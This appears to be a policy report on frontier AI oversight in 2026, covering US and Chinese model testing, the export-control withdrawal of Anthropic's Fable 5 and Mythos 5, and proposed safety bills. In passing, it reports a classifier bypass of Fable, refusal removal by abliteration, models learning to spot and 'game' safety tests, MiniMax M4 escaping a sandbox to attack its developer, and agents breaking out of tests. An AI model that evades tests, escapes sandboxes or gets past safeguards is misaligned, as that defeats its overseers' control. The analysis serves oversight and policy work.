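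*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of 10 attempts. The best American models did so in six or seven. On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the top models did on about 20.

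### How CAISI measures the gap, and its critics

To estimate how far behind a model is, CAISI uses a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these values to the results and converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

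The estimate depends on which benchmarks are used. On the ones DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind, and on one hard mathematics contest the two models tied at 96%. CAISI has the better case because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones that a developer could not have trained on. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests.

The comparison of safeguards has a bigger problem, which is that CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its own service. CAISI acknowledges that testing Z.ai's service could give different results. Testing without filters is right for a model that anyone can download, but the results are weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai treats its own customers.

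Politics also affects how people read these reports. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan ordered the work, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that the report contains no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or stolen data. That is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it does not affect the jailbreak figures. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department complains in Just Security that American testing has been too slow, recalling that CAISI needed no more than a week to test DeepSeek R1 after its release, but that the results then stalled inside the government.

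These tests measure what models can do and how easily people can misuse them. Their main limitation for assessing the claim about China is that they do not measure how often a Chinese company's agents break out of a test, which is what went wrong at OpenAI. Good results may also become harder to trust. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing it nearly as often as American models.

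### What Chinese rules require and what companies publish

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, from subversion and discrimination to leaks of trade secrets, and calls for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of questions. Most of these risks concern what a model writes. The China Media Project argues that such standards extend the Communist Party's control of information in the name of AI safety.

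Still, this gives Beijing a legal checkpoint before release, which Washington lacks, and Chinese officials could adapt it. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point about future Chinese models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. But the 2023 rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, so they would not have applied to a research model like the one behind most of OpenAI's July incident.

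Chinese guidance has moved closer to addressing severe risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to Do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a framework from the country's leading AI standards body that responds to recent advances in AI while keeping the Party's focus on content. A third version followed in September 2026 and covers agents and open-source models (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). In July the authorities began building a state safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as its concerns. Enforcement has also concentrated on content, and *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes much of the year's increase in enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated material.

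Courts may add some pressure to test. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, writes that under a new opinion from the Supreme People's Court, AI software providers are liable only if they were at fault. According to official commentary, developers also owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A developer that never tested its agents might find it harder to show that it had taken such care.

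Chinese companies have published very few safety test results for their AI models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The companies published safety results for only 31 of those specific models, and for only nine by launch. The total must include many small or old models that posed no serious danger, and companies may have tested others privately, but a foreign government could not have checked whether they did.

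This began to change in December 2026. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Ma (2026) reports that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version of its new M4 model. It also disclosed that M4 had shown it could escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences. Ma does not make clear how much of this happened in a controlled test. Either way, a Chinese developer disclosed something embarrassing about its model and a state newspaper praised it, which is hard to reconcile with automatic censorship.

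### Why open weights make a failed safeguard harder to repair

All the Chinese models that CAISI tested are open-weight, which makes faults harder to correct after release. OpenAI can add a filter to ChatGPT, ban an abusive customer or withdraw a model, and the change reaches every user. Moonshot cannot do this for Kimi K3 because it published the weights soon after the government test, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes, and it cannot recall the copies.

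Users can also remove safeguards on purpose. One technique, called abliteration, involves finding and suppressing the pattern inside a model that produces refusals. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. A higher refusal rate in the published version would stop casual misuse but not a determined group with its own servers.

In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found these models in use across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track, and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

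Open weights also have safety advantages. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, and so could any university with enough hardware. OpenAI, an American company, also released gpt-oss with open weights, and CAISI included that model in its first comparison.

The spread of open models also makes it less clear what it means for a catastrophe to begin in China. If a criminal in Europe strips the safeguards from a Chinese model and runs it on servers in Brazil, the Chinese government's habit of hiding accidents hardly matters, because European and Brazilian authorities would have to handle the crisis. The argument from Chernobyl and COVID-19 therefore applies mainly to accidents inside China, even though open release makes the safeguards on Chinese models important to everyone.

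### American incidents and the Chinese lag

The most serious known agent incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, involved models from American companies. This would be expected if accidents become more likely as capability grows. American developers have stronger models and enough compute to run tens of thousands of agents at once, while China's shortage of chips limits such experiments.

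Disclosure is too uneven for the count of reported incidents to show whether a catastrophe is likeliest to begin in China. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until Hugging Face had announced it, and a Chinese company whose agents attacked only Chinese systems might never have had to explain itself. Drexel and Kelley would say that their theory predicts the absence of Chinese reports. That may be true, but their theory is difficult to test if both reports and the absence of reports can count as evidence for it.

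Because of the lag of roughly eight months, dangerous abilities usually appear first in the United States, so Chinese developers can learn from American accidents and defenders everywhere have some time to prepare. But Drexel and Kelley replied to an earlier version of this point that people can steal, copy or modify advanced models and bring out dangers their developers did not expect. Open release strengthens their reply because it lets anyone copy and modify a model.

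Being behind could also make Chinese developers hurry, but this idea has little support. In the Armstrong model, a longer lead makes the race safer, and Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak evidence that players who had fallen behind took more risks.

On present evidence, the first serious accident with a new capability seems more likely to happen at an American company. Chinese officials seem more likely than American ones to hide an accident during the days when other countries could still limit the damage. That is a good reason to prepare for a Chinese accident, but it does not show that China is the most likely source of a catastrophe.

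### Preparing for an accident abroad

After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. AI has no equivalent, and the need is greater because an escaped model releases no radiation for other countries to detect, as a Swedish power plant did after Chernobyl. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends working with other countries, "including adversaries", on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen. A first message could be short, stating which model is involved, what it can reach and whether copies have left the company.

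CnAISDA, a network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute, could be the Chinese counterpart for such a channel. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of work by Chinese scientists and policy advisers concerned about frontier risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes how its staff presented a method for spotting early signs that an AI system is escaping control to audiences in Shanghai and Beijing. Technical contacts like these are useful, but in a crisis a scientist might still need political permission to use them.

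Drexel and Kelley therefore want the United States to monitor Chinese AI laboratories itself, as it has monitored Chinese biology laboratories and nuclear reactors. Monitoring and a hotline can interfere with each other, since a company that suspects foreign spying has more reason to conceal a failure. A government probably needs both, because a hotline doesn't help if the people at the other end don't yet know what has happened.

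Reporting at home also matters. Egan and colleagues propose protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, a centre where companies share information about threats, and a review after each serious incident. The reviews would preserve the kind of lessons that Drexel and Kelley say China loses. Officials would also need to know which hospitals, utilities and agencies run Chinese models so that they could warn those users about newly discovered faults.

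Egan and colleagues also want the government to write contingency plans for particular AI scenarios and rehearse them with companies. Chorev and Predd (2025) likewise argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* for planning before an AI-driven crisis. An exercise could begin with an unexplained attack on several banks, a denial from Beijing and an open-weight model that anyone might have used. Officials would have to practise acting before they knew who was responsible, as they probably would in a real case.

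Resilience helps even without a warning. Jackson, writing for RAND in July 2026, expects "normal AI accidents" to cause regular losses as the technology is used, and argues that a country that limits these losses can overtake one that adopted AI sooner. Suppose AI is worth 100 units a year to each of two countries. One starts immediately but loses 40 a year to accidents, while the other starts two years later and loses only 20. The later country catches up in total benefit eight years after the first one started, then moves ahead.

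This gives a government a competitive reason to pay for backup systems and emergency plans, even if it regards safety rules as a handicap in the race. But Jackson's argument mainly concerns incidents well short of a catastrophe. Practice with smaller failures should help in a larger one, but a hospital that can manage for a day without its network may not manage for a month. Neighbouring hospitals also cannot take its patients if the same attack has disabled them.

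## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the secret testing framework

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, three days after their release. It acted under export law, which it had previously used in AI mainly to limit chip sales. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an order that invited, but did not require, developers to let the government test such models.

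### Why officials feared the models

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive use. That month it became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network that AISI uses for tests.

American officials may have had more alarming evidence. According to a report in *The Economist*, cited in Ojha's *The AI Kill Switch*, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had compromised "almost all" of a classified environment within hours. Ojha notes that public reports don't make clear whether this was a live network or a test, or how much access and human help the model had. A test seems more likely. The story is better evidence of officials' concern than of the model's abilities.

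Later tests have given them more reason to worry. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI describes a simulated company network that its designers hardened and left without any deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, without human help, and carried out original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

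Both models had advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Breaking into a company with alert security staff would be harder. Still, AI developers took only about eight months to go from models that could break into the weak network to models that could break into the hardened one, and few hospitals or town councils can improve their defences that quickly.

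### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign an order on these risks on 21 May but cancelled the event. According to Newsday, he said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days. Competitive pressure therefore seems to have shortened the government's testing time, although Trump did not say which part of the draft he disliked.

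The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the review. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies they must consult. The agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

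A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public one. If a company planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could start testing at the beginning of September.

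The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would also give hackers a new target.

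The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have used this order to create one, because it invokes no statute that would allow it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable, and argues that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to detect when a model has become dangerous. That seems right, but a benchmark is of limited use if the developer of the most worrying model can refuse the test.

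### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

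The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick demanded that the company obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reposting a Bloomberg report). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

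Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. But the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, says that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He apparently did not explain what they could do with Fable that they could not do with other models.

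### How serious the bypass was

Fable's main protection against hackers is a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well. A trick that gets past the classifiers may therefore unlock only the harmless requests in this "safety margin", such as finding simple flaws for a programmer to repair. A "universal jailbreak" would be far worse, because it would give any user most of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos.

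According to Anthropic, the Amazon method reached only the safety margin. The company says it gave the same problems to other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable did not deprive Chinese or Russian intelligence of anything shown in Amazon's report. Sacks, however, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

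Anthropic had an obvious interest in its conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, while the government has not published the evidence for its own conclusion. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The fear of a worse bypass is still reasonable, because outside researchers found a weakness within days of release and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

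Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what other tools can already do
- how many kinds of attack it enables
- how little skill it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A score would not have settled the dispute, but it would have shown more precisely where the two sides disagreed.

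### Restoration, and the release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fortune (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Tech Policy Press notes that the permission extended to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress".

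The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order makes sense if the main concern is who uses a model, because officials could check a hundred organisations but not the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable returned the next day.

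The shutdown also harmed cyber defenders, angered Europeans and left American companies unsure of the rules, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad.

According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of organisations vetted by the federal government. The company limited the release under pressure from the administration, and said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

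### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's AI strategy requires suppliers to allow any lawful use. The Pentagon then tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein considers this step legally dubious, and the company was still fighting it in court in June. When the export order came, defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company.

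Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that a grudge was the whole explanation. The government treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before release rather than issuing a legal order afterwards. If Sacks is right that Anthropic also received a request and refused it, that could explain the difference. The public evidence does not settle what the government's motive was, and an official can act from both hostility and a real fear of hacking.

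### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that permits such a notice when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

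The main difficulty is that Anthropic did not send Fable to anyone. A user types a request, Anthropic's servers run the model, and the answer comes back over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that treating this as an export of the model is a considerable stretch.

For users inside the United States, the government would have to rely on the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in Ohio gives a Brazilian colleague controlled source code, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil. But the rule applies only when someone releases the technology itself, and a Fable user never sees the model's source code or weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. It had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

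Commerce's best reply may be that foreign rivals can copy a model through distillation, which needs only ordinary access. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing AI models to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. It would be odd if the possibility of slow and incomplete copying mattered for an AI model but not for other software.

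Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible, though unsettled. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. An answer that explains how to build one might therefore be an export even if access to the model is not. This theory fits the danger better, but it would justify controls on particular answers. A ban on all foreign use would also require the government to show that Fable's safeguards could not stop those answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought the existing law did not go that far.

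The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But only some of Anthropic's employees had access to them, and cutting off the foreign employees who did could have removed some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards.

The order was also much broader than the regulation it was based on. That regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order covered even a Canadian nurse asking Fable about a spreadsheet. Officials could answer that anyone can open an account under a false name, so only a general ban would keep spies out. This is a reasonable practical argument, but it would apply equally to almost any online service.

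Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked whether the Commerce Department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no review by other agencies had taken place and that none was required.

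The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the licence requirement a week later. That leaves a court little to block, so the legal question could remain open until the government sends another such letter.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until the start of August to design the voluntary testing framework. They reportedly finished on time but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain because AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release.

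The framework is known to leave out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist as saying it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open-weight families. A voluntary scheme could hardly bind Chinese developers, but leaving out open models means the United States supervises models that their owners can still correct or withdraw more closely than models that nobody can recall.

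Several groups have tried to obtain the framework's text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to enforce its request for information. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the framework while writing its own rules. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

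The government's own testers may also be losing some independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that officials had asked staff of the Commerce Department's testing centre to report informally to a White House office. The story gives the centre's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI. White House staff may only want technical advice quickly, but they are also responsible for the country's lead in AI. Because the testing framework is secret, outsiders could not tell whether politics had influenced a result.

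### The September accord and the auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a public agreement. It contains voluntary standards, including independent audits and protections against models getting into systems unintentionally (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026) questioned how anyone would enforce the agreement.

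The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them, although both run much of the computing power that the others use. The accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, which had adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, agreed some with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

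| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A failure of this kind led to the Hugging Face break-in. The executive order deals with what an outsider could do with a model, while the accord also deals with what a model might do by itself.

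The commitments have other weaknesses. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the commitments set no date for finishing the audit. Each company also chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside evaluators working inside the company, so the auditors may make more difference at Meta or SpaceX. How useful the audits are will depend on whether the auditors can see training runs and internal deployment and publish what they learn.

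### Licensing without rules, or speed against a threat

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order created an involuntary licensing system in practice, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. These critics have a good case, since OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best products overnight, and no developer is likely to regard the next request as entirely optional.

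There are reasons to act quickly and quietly, though. Writing a regulation with public consultation takes months, and a universal jailbreak could spread in hours. Describing a bypass in public would help people copy it. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and foreign spies could learn which attacks worry the agency most. The government was also trying to repair its own systems. Under the executive order, agencies had to prioritise their cyber defences by 2 July, so keeping Fable offline in June might have given them more time, although there is no public evidence that Lutnick intended this.

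These reasons justify keeping the benchmark and the bypass secret for a while, but they do not explain why the government must also hide the procedure, including who can order a withdrawal, what evidence they need and how soon a company can answer. Knowing how many days a company has to reply would help a foreign spy very little.

The government could also have run a technical check and still acted quickly. War on the Rocks argues that the real failure was the lack of a trusted process for evaluating the claim, so officials took one technology company's word over another's. CAISI could have compared Fable with a few older models under a short emergency order, and the government could then have lifted the order or explained why it should continue. The actual restrictions lasted 18 days.

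Amazon's report also led directly to the shutdown of a product in which Amazon had a stake. Other companies may now hesitate to tell the government about a weakness in a partner's model, and a less scrupulous company might report a trivial weakness in a rival's. Clear criteria for severity would reduce both problems.

The withdrawal did little to slow the AI race, because it stopped Anthropic from selling its best models while competitors kept selling models with similar hacking abilities. If the order had lasted for months, it could have moved customers from Anthropic, whose safeguards CAISI reportedly admired, to developers with weaker safeguards.

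Anthropic wrote in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. Only Congress can create that process, and until it does, an administration that wants to stop a dangerous model will have to persuade the developer or rely again on a reading of export law that no court has confirmed.

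## Proposals for binding tests: three bills in Congress and the EU's powers

As of early December 2026, three proposals in Congress would legally require outside safety checks on frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward the FRONTIER Act in July. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. None is law, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. The European Union already has binding rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against AI developers since 2 August 2026.

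### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act puts heavier duties on bigger developers. This paragraph describes the July version, which Trahan was revising in November. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time it is released, and must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

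A developer with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years must also write a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it did. The top tier starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. Companies in this tier must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Commerce official, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards behind it are good enough.

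The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a model as good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. If a verifier measured risk by multiplying probability by damage, a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass as long as its expected benefits exceeded $10 billion. The definition sets no upper limit on risk and does not settle whether keeping ahead of China counts as a benefit.

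The verifier would see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time. But the bill sets no waiting period before a release, so a company could launch a model between reports. Six months is also a long time given how quickly models' hacking ability has improved recently.

The checks would also start late. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce issued a licence on the day its rules were due, the largest developers could wait until the middle of 2028 to hire one.

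The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The suspension could last up to 45 days provisionally and 90 days under a final order. Renewal would require a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to a federal court. Ordinary violations of the act would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million.

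The word "imminent" may be less restrictive than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of such harm. Under a literal reading, the secretary needs to show only that the risk exists now. A developer would surely argue that Congress meant a disaster about to happen, and a court would have to decide.

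Federal officials would be able to restrict a model on that ground only through these orders. But this might not prevent a repeat of the June 2026 withdrawal, because Lutnick based his letter to Anthropic on the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Officials could call that a different ground and use export law again.

### The other bills and Anthropic's draft

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes similar duties in the SAFE AI Act, including safety frameworks, incident reports and outside review. Maloy said companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which suggests an earlier check than the FRONTIER Act's half-yearly reports.

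Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued for a law requiring every AI company to admit truly independent monitors who evaluate and report risks from inside. This would make mandatory the kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic now grant to METR, so a company could not end it after an unwelcome report.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the bill's main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay the evaluators who examine them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but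 the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | SAFE AI Act, November outline | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Outside review | Periodic evaluation by registered evaluators |
| Stopping a model | Commerce order, which the developer can challenge | Emergency power against a "serious and immediate danger" | Government must first persuade a court |
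| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI safety | States may go further | Overrides some state laws |

The difference over courts matters most in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and defend its decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires it to win in court before acting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That seems right, at least if the June letter was lawful. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after it lost two products to a letter with no specifics. But the FRONTIER Act deals with that problem through written findings, short time limits and a quick hearing, and still lets the government act within hours.

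The other main dispute is over state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act where they deal with transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue over violations. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal framework so far, but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful on balance. Anthropic faced similar criticism over its own bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

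A single national rule is easier for companies to follow, but a weak one would do real damage if it also prevented California from acting. The damage would be worse if the federal act replaced state audit rules on the day it passed, because the first verifier might not start work for more than a year.

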